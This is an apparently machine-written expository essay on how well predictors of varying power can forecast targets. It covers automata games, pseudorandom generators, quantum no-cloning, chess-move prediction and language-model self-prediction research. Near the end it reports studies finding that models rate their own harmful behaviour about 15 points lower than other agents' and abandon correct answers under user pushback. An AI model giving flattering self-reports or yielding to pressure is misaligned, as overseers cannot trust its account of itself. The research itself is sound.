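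Neyman and Spencer's predictor plays through a long list of random strings, each slightly longer than n bits. If a string agrees with the target's moves almost everywhere, the predictor keeps repeating a stretch of it. The target has only n states, so within that string it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it loops too. Because the predictor tolerates a few mismatches, it needs fewer strings. They leave open how well a predictor can do with substantially fewer states, such as 1.5<sup>n</sup>.

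Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, sets a stricter standard: a single fixed automaton must beat every n-state target, losing only a finite number of rounds to each. Makarov proves that such an automaton needs at least nearly 2<sup>n</sup> states, and that 2<sup>n</sup> times some fixed power of n is enough. Makarov presents this as an improvement on Ben-Porath, but Neyman had already found the same threshold for the average score, so the new contribution is proving it for the stricter standard.

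The construction works because a predictor that never loses needs to know only which moves the target makes as it keeps losing, not what it does after winning a round. From any starting state, a target that keeps losing passes through at most n states and then loops. For n = 10, this gives fewer than 41,000 patterns of moves, compared with about 10<sup>24</sup> complete ten-state automata. Makarov puts many copies of every pattern into a ring in random order. The predictor follows one pattern until it loses a round, then jumps to the next. A random ring has some chance of beating every target, so at least one ring must beat them all, although the proof doesn't identify one.

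For n = 10, Makarov's formulas give a ring of about 900 million states, while Ben-Porath's method would need about 10<sup>25</sup>. For the lower bound, Makarov considers targets that repeat a string of n bits. The predictor needs a separate loop of at least n states for each string, counting rotations as the same string and excluding repetitions of shorter ones. That leaves 99 strings when n = 10, so a predictor needs at least 990 states to beat every ten-state target.

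The gap looks far smaller in bits:

| What the predictor knows about a ten-state target | States that are enough | Bits of memory |
|---|---|---|
| The table and the starting state | 10 | 4 |
| The table but not the starting state | 100 | 7 |
| Only the number of states | about 900 million | 30 |

The target needs 4 bits to record which state it is in. The second row comes from a known result that n<sup>2</sup> states are enough when the predictor lacks only the target's starting state. Makarov's numerical tests for n up to 4 suggest that n states may be enough. In the last row, the predictor needs most of the memory because it doesn't know the target's moves. A predictor that knows which state follows each of the target's losses still needs nearly 2<sup>n</sup> states if it doesn't know which move each state makes.

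This bit count includes only the memory that changes during play. An automaton with 900 million states also has a huge table, which must be stored or recomputed.

Learning with little memory can also take a very long time. Ben-Porath's predictor might lose 10<sup>24</sup> rounds to a ten-state target before it reaches the right hypothesis, which would take about 30 million years at a billion rounds a second. A predictor that could store the whole record, and check all 10<sup>24</sup> automata against it after every round, could play whatever most of the surviving candidates would play. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of them, so it would make at most 80 mistakes. Neyman and Spencer cite a general result that a predictor with enough memory wins nearly all of the first T rounds if T is much larger than n log n.

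To be sure of beating every automaton with 1,000 states, a predictor needs 2<sup>1000</sup> states, which take about 1,000 bits of memory, or 125 bytes. But a target with 300 bits of working memory can be in 2<sup>300</sup> different states, and a predictor would need about 2<sup>300</sup> bits, or 10<sup>90</sup>, to be sure of beating every automaton of that size. That is about as much information as the universe contains, according to an estimate by Lloyd quoted in Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*. A predictor that has the target's code needs little more than 300 bits.

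### Targets with short programs

Nearly all automata with 2<sup>300</sup> states have no description shorter than their tables, which are too long to write down. But a real target with 300 bits of memory runs a program that someone wrote, so it may be more useful to ask how well a predictor can learn targets with short programs.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018), a report first issued in 2006, answers this question for targets that produce an endless sequence of bits. The predictor sees the sequence so far and forecasts the next bit. It "learns" the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Legg gives the predictor unlimited time and working memory and limits only its complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that makes the same forecasts. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

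A simple predictor can learn some complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that becomes all zeros, even if a million random bits come first. But for every predictor, an avoider that runs a copy of it can produce a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. The avoider's program is only a few instructions longer than the predictor's, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. Forecasting with probabilities doesn't help, because the avoider can output whichever bit the predictor rates less likely.

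A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. If it were much simpler, there would be a sequence of complexity below n that it cannot learn, which contradicts the assumption that it learns all such sequences.

Legg also shows that a complexity only slightly above n is enough. Such a predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one that agrees with the record. To avoid waiting forever for programs that have stopped producing output, its code includes the number of programs that never stop producing output. For n = 1,000, this makes the predictor about 1,020 bits long, plus a fixed amount for the rest of its instructions. No general method can compute that number for every n, so although these predictors exist, nobody can build all of them.

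By this measure, a predictor that can learn any target whose code takes up a megabyte needs about a megabyte of code itself. That is a modest size for a program, but running all the candidates takes an astronomical amount of time and working memory. Legg points out that the lower bound still holds if complexity takes account of time or memory, because reversing one bit takes almost no extra time or memory.

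A general predictor can be much shorter if it doesn't have to predict very slow targets. Hibbard cites another of Legg's results: for any computable time limit, there is a predictor that learns every sequence whose program stays within it. If the limit is 2<sup>n</sup> steps for the first n bits, then by n = 400 it exceeds 10<sup>120</sup>, Lloyd's estimate of the number of operations the universe has performed. One predictor with a fairly short program could therefore learn any sequence that anything in the universe has been able to generate, although it would take far too long to run.

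### When the target is learning too

Legg's targets don't depend on the forecasts. Hibbard lets the target see the predictor's past guesses and try not to match the next one, which makes the game matching pennies between two arbitrary programs.

Hibbard proves that for any computable limit on the steps per round, some predictor wins every round from some point on against every target that keeps within the limit. In round n, the predictor runs every possible target program of up to n bits on its own past guesses, stopping each program at the limit. It discards the programs that disagree with the target's actual moves and guesses the next move given by the first program left on its list. Each wrong program can cause only one wrong guess, because the target's actual move then rules it out. By round 50 there are over two quadrillion programs to run, so the predictor itself goes far beyond the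 limit.

If such a predictor reverses its outputs, it becomes a target that eventually evades every predictor within the limit. Hibbard concludes, as Lewis and Richardson did for Scriven's avoider, that the contest is an arms race in computing resources. In Hibbard's contest, though, neither side starts with the other's code, so the winner needs enough computing to try out every possible opponent, vastly more than it would need to simulate one.

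Hibbard also ran experiments on a more realistic scale, with two players that used lookup tables to learn each other's habits. The tables normally started at the same size. A player gained table space when it won a round and lost space when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the memory and kept it.

Hibbard's results are compatible with Ben-Porath's theorem that a moderately larger automaton gains no lasting advantage. Ben-Porath's target picks the best random mixture of strategies for its size, while Hibbard's players follow one particular learning method that a player with a larger table can exploit. Hibbard's rules also reward each win with more memory, so even a slight benefit from size would compound. The experiments therefore don't show how much more memory a player needs to win.

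When Hibbard made the players choose at random more often, neither could keep all the memory. The random choices came from an ordinary pseudorandom number generator, which simple lookup tables couldn't learn to predict. Truly random moves would win half the rounds against any opponent, but Hibbard's theorem implies that an opponent with enough computing power would eventually predict the pseudorandom ones.

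## How can a weaker agent stay unpredictable to a stronger predictor?

A weaker target can stay unpredictable by tossing a fair coin, which takes almost no computing, whereas escaping by calculation takes more computing than the predictor has. Suppose the target plays 0 for heads and 1 for tails in each round of matching pennies, and the predictor guesses 0 with probability q. The guess is right with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is one half whatever q is. The predictor may have the target's code, a record of every past round and unlimited time, but none of these gives it any information about the next toss.

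Tossing a coin protects the target only if the coin is fair, the tosses are independent, and the predictor can't see the result before it guesses. If the coin lands heads 55 per cent of the time, a predictor that knows this can guess heads every time and win 55 rounds in 100. A target that tosses a fair coin also gives up the chance to exploit a poor predictor, because it wins only half the rounds on average, even against one that guesses 0 every time.

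### How many random bits are enough?

Choosing by a fair coin flip uses one random bit per round. A target may not have that many, because true randomness can be hard to get and, as Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018) point out in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, people are bad at producing random-looking sequences. Budinich and Fortnow (2018) analyzed a target with fewer random bits than rounds in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*.

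Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the target has 20 secret random bits. It can repeat them, scramble them, or combine them with the predictor's past guesses. The predictor knows the target's program but not the bits, so it faces 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible secrets. In each round, it does the following:

1. Run the target's program with every secret still on the list, to find the move each one leads to.
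2. Guess the more common move.
3. See the target's actual move, and cross off every secret that led to the other one.

As with the predictor that checked every ten-state automaton, each wrong guess removes at least half of the list, so the predictor can guess wrong at most 20 times in the game. On average, it guesses wrong at most 10 times and wins at least 90 rounds out of 100.

To prove the average, Budinich and Fortnow give the predictor one point for each right guess and subtract one for each wrong guess. They add this score to the number of bits the predictor has learned about the secret, where halving the list counts as one bit. The sum rises by at least 1 per round on average, so it averages at least 100 after 100 rounds. The predictor can learn at most 20 bits, so its score must average at least 80, which means at least 90 right guesses on average. More generally, if the target has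 (1 − γ)n random bits for n rounds, the predictor can average at least γ points per round.

The target gets the most out of its secret when the remaining possibilities split evenly:

| Share of remaining secrets that lead to the more common move | Chance of a wrong guess | Bits the predictor learns, on average | Bits learned per wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.81 | 3.2 |
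| 90% | 10% | 0.47 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.08 | 8 |

Scrambling the 20 bits therefore can't improve on playing them as ordinary coin tosses and then playing 0 for the remaining 80 rounds. Against this plan, the predictor gets an average of 10 of the first 20 rounds right and all of the last 80. No predictor could average more, so the figure of 90 is exact.

The same reasoning shows that when both players are short of random bits, there is no Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only its own. If each player had 20 bits for 100 rounds, each could average at least 0.8 points per round against the other's strategy, so in equilibrium both would already be earning that much. That is impossible because one player's gain is the other's loss. With 80 bits each, the players can get close to equilibrium. Both toss coins for 80 rounds, then one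 plays 0 every time while the other alternates, and neither could gain more than 0.2 points per round by switching. Budinich and Fortnow prove that this trade-off between random bits and closeness to equilibrium is exact.

Hubáček and colleagues extend the result from matching pennies to every two-player zero-sum game that requires randomness when played once. If the players repeat such a game for n rounds and have unlimited computing power, each needs a number of random bits proportional to n.

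This is because neither player can safely reuse old randomness. Suppose that, at some point the game can reach, the players' plans for the next round aren't an equilibrium of that round on its own. Then one player can gain by changing its move in that round and then playing a safe strategy that guarantees the normal payoff for the rest of the game, so the original plans weren't an equilibrium of the whole game. In rock-paper-scissors, each round needs a fresh choice among three equally likely moves, which takes about 1.58 random bits, so 100 rounds take about 158.

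An agent needs a constant supply of randomness only when others gain from guessing its moves, so some games that are not zero-sum need far less. Hubáček and colleagues prove that if every player has some equilibrium that gives it a higher payoff than the worst the others can force on it, the repeated game has an equilibrium that uses a fixed total number of random bits, however many rounds there are. Players can follow a predictable schedule for most of the game because anyone who departs from it stands to lose the better outcome later.

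### Stretching a short secret

A laptop can easily check a million possible secrets, but a 128-bit secret has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possibilities. A machine that checked a billion billion per second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. The bound of Budinich and Fortnow still holds, so a target with 128 random bits can cause an unlimited predictor at most 64 wrong guesses on average, even in a game of a million rounds. But a predictor with a realistic amount of time may be unable to keep its errors that low.

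The target can use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short, secret random string (the seed) into a long one that looks random to any observer within a stated computing limit. The target runs the generator on its seed and plays the output one bit at a time. This works even if the predictor knows the generator's code, as long as it doesn't know the seed.

For this to work, the generator must have next-bit unpredictability, a requirement that Hubáček and colleagues trace to Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali. Any predictor that sees all the output so far, and whose number of steps stays below a fixed power of the output length n, must have a probability of at most 1/2 + 1/n<sup>c</sup> of guessing the next bit correctly. This must hold for every constant c once n is large enough. For c = 2 and n = 1,000, the limit is 50.0001 per cent. A generator that repeats a 20-bit seed fails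 because anyone can predict its output from the 21st bit onwards.

Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that if no fast predictor can guess a generator's next bit noticeably better than chance, the generator passes every fast test of randomness. Suppose a test accepts 60 per cent of a generator's 100-bit outputs but only 50 per cent of truly random strings. If the generator's bits replace those of a random string one at a time from the left, the acceptance rate rises by 10 percentage points over 100 replacements, so at least one replacement raises it by at least 0.1 points. A predictor can use the test to guess that bit. It takes the generator's earlier bits, adds a random guess and fills the rest of the string with random bits. If the test accepts the string, the predictor keeps its guess; otherwise it reverses it. It will be right at least 50.1 per cent of the time. Any fast test that distinguishes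 the generator's output from random bits can therefore be turned into a fast predictor.

Whether such generators exist depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because no one knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. In 1999 Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. If one-way functions exist, the seed can be as short as any fixed power of n. If the seed length is the square root of n, for example, a target needs 1,000 random bits for a million rounds.

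Budinich and Fortnow apply this to matching pennies. If both players must run in polynomial time (fewer steps than some fixed power of n), near-equilibria with such short seeds exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

Without one-way functions, short seeds would fail in every zero-sum game that needs randomness. Hubáček and colleagues describe a fast predictor that uses a learning algorithm by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum to reconstruct the opponent's seed as the game goes on, then plays the best reply. But they prove only that it gains a noticeable advantage, and leave open whether a fast predictor could win as much as an unlimited one.

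### Which predictors does a generator defeat?

A cryptographic generator must, by definition, be secure against every polynomial-time predictor, which means that for each one, the predictor's advantage becomes negligible once n is large enough. The target chooses its generator first, and the predictor may then take far more time. A generator that takes n<sup>2</sup> steps must still be unpredictable to predictors that take n<sup>5</sup> or n<sup>50</sup>. At n = 1,000, the target would take a million steps and the n<sup>5</sup> predictor would take 10<sup>15</sup>.

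However, "large enough" depends on the predictor. The definition gives no guarantee for a particular seed length, such as 128 bits, and for any given length some predictor has enough time to try every seed. Cryptographers therefore choose a length by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need.

A second kind of generator is built for a fixed limit on the predictor's time. For every such limit, there is a generator that defeats predictors within it. Budinich and Fortnow point out that these generators can have much shorter seeds, only a constant times log n bits. They are useful for replacing the coin tosses in randomised algorithms, but they may take longer to run than the predictors they defeat, so they don't help an agent with less computing power than its opponent.

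A predictor with exponential time beats both kinds by trying every seed. Once it has seen somewhat more output than the seed's length, usually only one seed still fits, and it can use that seed to predict every later bit correctly. The target can respond by using a longer seed, since each extra bit doubles the predictor's search but typically adds little to the target's work.

The time hierarchy theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it protects a target much less than a secure generator would. It guarantees only that each fast general predictor fails on some target, which may be rare and may need more time than the predictor has. With a secure generator, the predictor would be wrong about a slower target in about half of all rounds, for nearly every seed. Nobody has proved that any generator is secure in this sense. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems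 are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. It is easy to check whether a seed fits the record, so if P equalled NP, a predictor could quickly find one that does.

The seed must stay secret. A predictor that learns it can run the generator itself and, as Aaronson remarked, needs only slightly more computing power than the target.

### What the 2026 results did to hardness assumptions

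In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition has at most three parts, such as "x or y or not z". Trying every assignment takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2<sup>εn</sup> steps for some fixed ε above zero.

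OpenAI and Anthropic each published a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of both algorithms as 2<sup>O(n log log n/√(log n))</sup>. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments as well as determining whether one exists. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's proof also has a version in the proof checker Lean, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough for the disproof.

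The saving grows extremely slowly. Without constant factors, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables, 0.66n for 2<sup>100</sup> and 0.13n for 2<sup>10,000</sup>. The constants reduce the saving much further. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even with his improvements, the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older methods for general 3-SAT only above roughly 2<sup>8,600,000,000</sup> variables. He also argues that no algorithm with the same grid structure could beat those methods below about 2<sup>6,000</sup> variables, which is still far more than the roughly 2<sup>266</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

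Hundreds of theorems had relied on the hypothesis, but most need only small changes. Brunner and colleagues replace it with an older conjecture by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt, which rules out 3-SAT algorithms that take 2<sup>n^(1 − ε)</sup> steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are slower than that, so they don't contradict the older conjecture. One affected problem is finding a closed route that visits each of the n junctions in a flat network exactly once. The old hypothesis ruled out any method much faster than 2<sup>√n</sup> steps, and the replacement still rules out methods that take 2<sup>n^0.49</sup> steps.

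The disproof does not show that one-way functions don't exist. The new algorithms are far slower than polynomial time, and they don't help a predictor find a seed. A predictor could count the seeds that fit the record and lead to a 1 next by translating the problem into a formula and counting its satisfying assignments. But the standard translation adds a variable for every gate of a circuit that computes the generator's output, so a 128-bit seed and a circuit of 100,000 gates give a formula with over 100,000 variables. Trying all 2<sup>128</sup> seeds would be far faster than running either new algorithm on that formula.

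The disproof is more worrying as a reason for caution about unproved assumptions than as a security threat. Impagliazzo said that the result doesn't threaten security, but that extensions of it might eventually require stronger encryption. Ryan Williams, whose memory-saving simulation had also surprised other theorists, said in an AFP interview in The Standard that he had long been a prominent sceptic of the hypothesis.

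Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on a version of AES that uses fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard requires. The attack doesn't affect AES as people use it. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, matters for unpredictability because encrypting the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with a secret key is a common way to build a pseudorandom generator. The same work also significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that no production system depends on.

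In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two American standards meant to withstand quantum computers rely on such problems. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's explanation that the algorithm beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and is far slower for the keys in use. Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in the structured lattices behind these standards, but three companion papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones.

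A more serious announcement followed in December, when OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so replacing a faulty program wouldn't fix them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect the American post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, but plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

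On December 2, the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* links this instruction to the lattice papers, but OpenAI and Anthropic say that the government's announcement that day referred to their unpublished findings.

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any particular pseudorandom generator is weaker than it seemed. The advice to move to post-quantum standards suggests the problem is in public-key methods, which let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. A target that only wants to hide its next move doesn't need public-key methods and can use a generator based on AES or a similar cipher, which relies on different mathematics.

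A cautious target can also run two unrelated generators with independent seeds and flip each bit from the first whenever the corresponding bit from the second is 1. The combined sequence stays unpredictable if either generator is secure. The cryptographers thezvi quotes similarly recommend combining encryption schemes with different mathematical foundations.

A target also has an advantage over someone who encrypts a message, because its generator only has to resist attack until the target moves. After that, a forecast of the move is useless, whereas a spy can store an encrypted message and read it ten years later, when a better attack may exist. But if the target keeps using the same seed, an attack found later exposes all its future moves.

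### Can the predictor copy the target?

These defences all fail if the predictor can read the secret. If the target runs on an ordinary computer, anyone with access to its memory can copy its seed perfectly without leaving a trace. A stored supply of truly random bits can be copied in the same way. The target is safer if it generates each random bit only when it acts, for example by detecting whether a radioactive atom decays in the next second. According to standard quantum mechanics, nothing beforehand determines the result, so even a perfect copy of the target would give the predictor only the odds.

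Quantum mechanics also limits copying, because the no-cloning theorem shows that no device can duplicate an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Take a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, and suppose a device could turn a 0 into two 0s and a 1 into two 1s. A qubit can also be in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and measuring it then gives each result half the time. Under quantum theory, the device acts on each part of a superposition as it would on that part alone, so its output is a superposition of "two 0s" and "two 1s". Measurements of these two qubits always agree, but measurements of two independent copies would agree only half the time, so the device has failed to copy the qubit.

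In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson uses the no-cloning theorem to describe how people might be unpredictable in principle. Suppose some of a person's choices depend on quantum states in or around the brain that nobody can learn without disturbing them. A predictor then couldn't copy that person exactly while leaving the original intact. Aaronson wants a stronger kind of unpredictability than chance, since physicists can give accurate odds for chance events such as radioactive decay. A predictor that doesn't know the quantum state may not even know the right odds. He calls such states "freebits" and suggests that they would have to date back to the early universe without leaving any record that a predictor could consult. He presents this as a speculation that science might refute.

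One objection is that brains are warm and wet, so any superposition involving whole neurons should disappear almost at once. Aaronson replies that he doesn't need the brain to be a quantum computer, only for a molecular event, such as the opening of a sodium channel in a cell membrane, to occasionally determine whether a neuron fires. Whether such events change decisions, and how quickly, is an empirical question. If a scan of the brain's connections and larger-scale activity turned out to be enough to reproduce a person's choices, the quantum details wouldn't matter.

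Aaronson also considers a computer program that takes its random input from a gerbil running around in a box. If the gerbil's brain can't be copied, the program and gerbil together are as unpredictable as a person would be, yet the gerbil hardly seems to make the program free. He answers that the gerbil and the program are easy to separate, whereas a brain may have no clean boundary between the part that decides and the source of its noise. This may be a good answer about freedom, but a predictor with the program's code can still forecast what the program will do for each signal from the gerbil.

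The no-cloning theorem rules out only perfect copies. For a single unknown qubit, the best general-purpose copier makes two imperfect copies, each of which would pass a test for the original state five times out of six. If the target prepares the same state repeatedly, a predictor can measure many examples and estimate the odds of each measurement result.

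## Do stronger systems forecast weaker ones better in practice?

A stronger predictor can forecast its target by running a copy, but only if it has the target's code. Nobody has the code of a chess player or a survey respondent, and people who forecast language models often don't have the models' code either. In published tests, powerful systems with little data about the target have therefore often predicted it less accurately than weaker systems with more data.

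### Chess players

Chess programs have been stronger than the best humans since about 2005. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested how well they forecast human moves, using games from Lichess, a free chess website. Lichess players have an average rating of about 1,500, and one in ten is above 2,000. For each 100-point band from 1,100 to 1,900, the researchers took about 500,000 positions and counted how often a program chose the move that the human had played. An average position offers at least 20 legal moves, so random guesses would seldom match.

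Stockfish, the leading program at the time, matched between 33 and 41 per cent of the players' moves. The researchers tested 15 versions of it, each with a different limit on how far ahead it could search. A low limit makes Stockfish play badly, but the versions that searched furthest were the best predictors at nearly every level of player, probably because even weak players are trying to find good moves. Leela, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself, did better, but its best version matched only 46 per cent. A slightly weaker version matched 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

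Maia was the same kind of network, trained on human games. It had nine versions, one for each rating band, each trained on 12 million games. They matched between 46 and 53 per cent of players' moves, and each did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. Letting Maia search ahead cut its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, because searching finds better moves that the player may not have seen.

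Newer models have improved on this. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one for all ratings. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared several models on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games, leaving out opening moves and moves by players who were nearly out of time. The number of parameters (adjustable values) in a network is a rough measure of its size.

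| Predictor | Parameters | Sees earlier moves | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | yes | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | yes | 55.4% |
| Allie, trained on human games | 355 million | yes | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | yes | 57.1% |

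GPT-3.5 is over 2,000 times the size of the largest Maia-3 and did worse. Among models with the same training data, size helps only a little. Making Maia-3 16 times larger raised its accuracy by 1.7 points. Monroe and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games that Leela had played against itself. It became strong enough for Leela to beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. The same design can therefore learn to win or to imitate people well, depending on the games used to train it.

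The predictor also needs to know about the game in progress. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, trained a 15-million-parameter network on a single graphics processor for a month, then tested versions with different information on 1.1 million positions. The version that saw only the board and the players' ratings matched 47.6 per cent of moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9 per cent, and adding the time on the clock raised it to 55.2. The benefit might be smaller for a better network, since the board-only version scored well below Maia-2's published results. Still, Monroe and colleagues also found that Maia-3 predicted much better when it saw the previous seven positions. (The scores of Otter and Maia-3 aren't comparable, because Otter's test used slower games and included the openings.)

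Weaker players were harder to predict. Otter matched 49.5 per cent of moves by players rated below 1100 and 57.4 per cent by those rated 1900 to 1999. The Maia study suggests a reason, since its models were more accurate when one move was clearly best and when the player made a good move. A position usually offers many more bad moves than good ones, and Kumar S notes that Otter underestimates how often people blunder. In the theory, weak targets are programs with few steps or little memory, but a bad chess player isn't a shorter program than a good one.

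### Do language models have an advantage in predicting themselves?

If a language model's random choices are switched off, running a copy of it is usually enough to forecast its answer. The more interesting test is whether the model can forecast its own answer without writing it out, and whether it can do this better than an outsider.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tried this with models that are now old. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it were asked to continue a list of animals. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Then they tested both on new kinds of task, without letting them reason in writing.

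| Target | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples.

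Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. While processing the question, Llama may begin to compute the animal it would name and then read off the second letter. Llama can do this because it is the target and so has the target's code. GPT-4o lacks that code, and its greater ability doesn't compensate.

This would also explain where self-prediction failed. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the tone of a film review or the main character's name in a story they would write. A model does a limited amount of computing before it produces its first word, which may be enough to work out a one-word answer but not to compose a story.

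Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. The training also changed how GPT-4o answered other questions. Where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The models therefore weren't simply reciting facts they had learned about themselves.

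The advantage disappeared for one trait that matters in practice, which is some models' tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted whether it would be swayed like this with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Challenges to the self-prediction result

One objection is that the advantage comes from similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Song and colleagues, who found that models are better at predicting models that resemble them. Every model resembles itself most, and Song and colleagues found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain. The objection matters a great deal to the question of whether models are aware of their own thoughts. It matters less for forecasting,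 where it may be useful that a model closely related to the target can predict it fairly well.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) applies a standard, also from Song and colleagues, that a model must beat any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computing or less. In the self-report tests the paper examined, a simple formula applied to a numerical representation of the question did as well as the model. An outsider could therefore have got the answer from the question with very little computing and no access to the model's internal state.

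Attempts to find a self-prediction advantage on other tasks have mostly failed. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained models to predict whether their own and other models' answers would be correct, and found no consistent benefit from self-prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. The training helped a lot, but each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself.

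*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a more positive result after training Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. The model could then predict its first word without being trained to make such forecasts. However, an outsider with the training data could have looked the words up.

One way to reconcile these results is that a model has an advantage over an outsider when the forecast depends on an arbitrary detail of a short answer, such as its second letter. Whether a question is hard, or whether a user's objection will sway a model, depends more on things an outsider can learn from examples.

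The largest recent test, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), supports this. It compared forecasts for 12 models on nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, with a separate rate for each academic subject. A good forecast would identify the subjects in which the model did this most often. The table gives the average correlation between forecast and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

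| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the test | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own rates on other parts of the test | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
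| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The best forecasts used data about similar systems and no input from the target. Claude Sonnet 4 is older than several of the targets, including Claude Sonnet 5, but on average it made better use of a model's record than the model itself did. Asking models about themselves also introduced a bias. On tests of harmful behaviour, models forecasting from a description gave figures about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

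More capable models didn't seem to give more accurate self-reports. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the correlation for direct self-reports was only 0.02 higher for the most advanced models than for the smaller ones, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement.

Data about other models also has limits. In one test, models acted as agents that had to follow a company's policies, and almost all the reliable variation in their behaviour was specific to each model. The average of other models did not help predict a model's behaviour (correlation −0.09). Self-reports were also poor predictors, with a correlation of only 0.11 even when the model saw the exact opening of each task.

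Blandfort and Pawar's results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues because the two studies tested different kinds of forecast. A model computes a particular answer each time it runs, so it might learn to identify that answer early. But it never computes how often it would give in across hundreds of conversations, and to find that rate by simulation it would have to run itself many times.

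Training can teach a model some facts about its own behaviour, but Blandfort and Pawar found that it also changes that behaviour. After fine-tuning on its own record, a model partly described how it had behaved before the fine-tuning. The improvement also didn't carry over to other kinds of behaviour.

### Reading the target's internal state

An outsider can use a model's internal activity to help forecast its answer, without relying on what the model reports. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) tested this on models that reasoned in writing about multiple-choice questions before answering. It trained a simple classifier to forecast the final choice from the numbers inside the network just before the model wrote its first word. The classifier did better than chance on every set of questions.

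This classifier is tiny compared with the model it predicts, and it doesn't simulate the reasoning that follows. It has an advantage because the model has already done some of the computation by the time the classifier reads its state. But better than chance is a low standard, and the classifier can't detect a choice the model hasn't made yet.

### Predicting capable models and several agents at once

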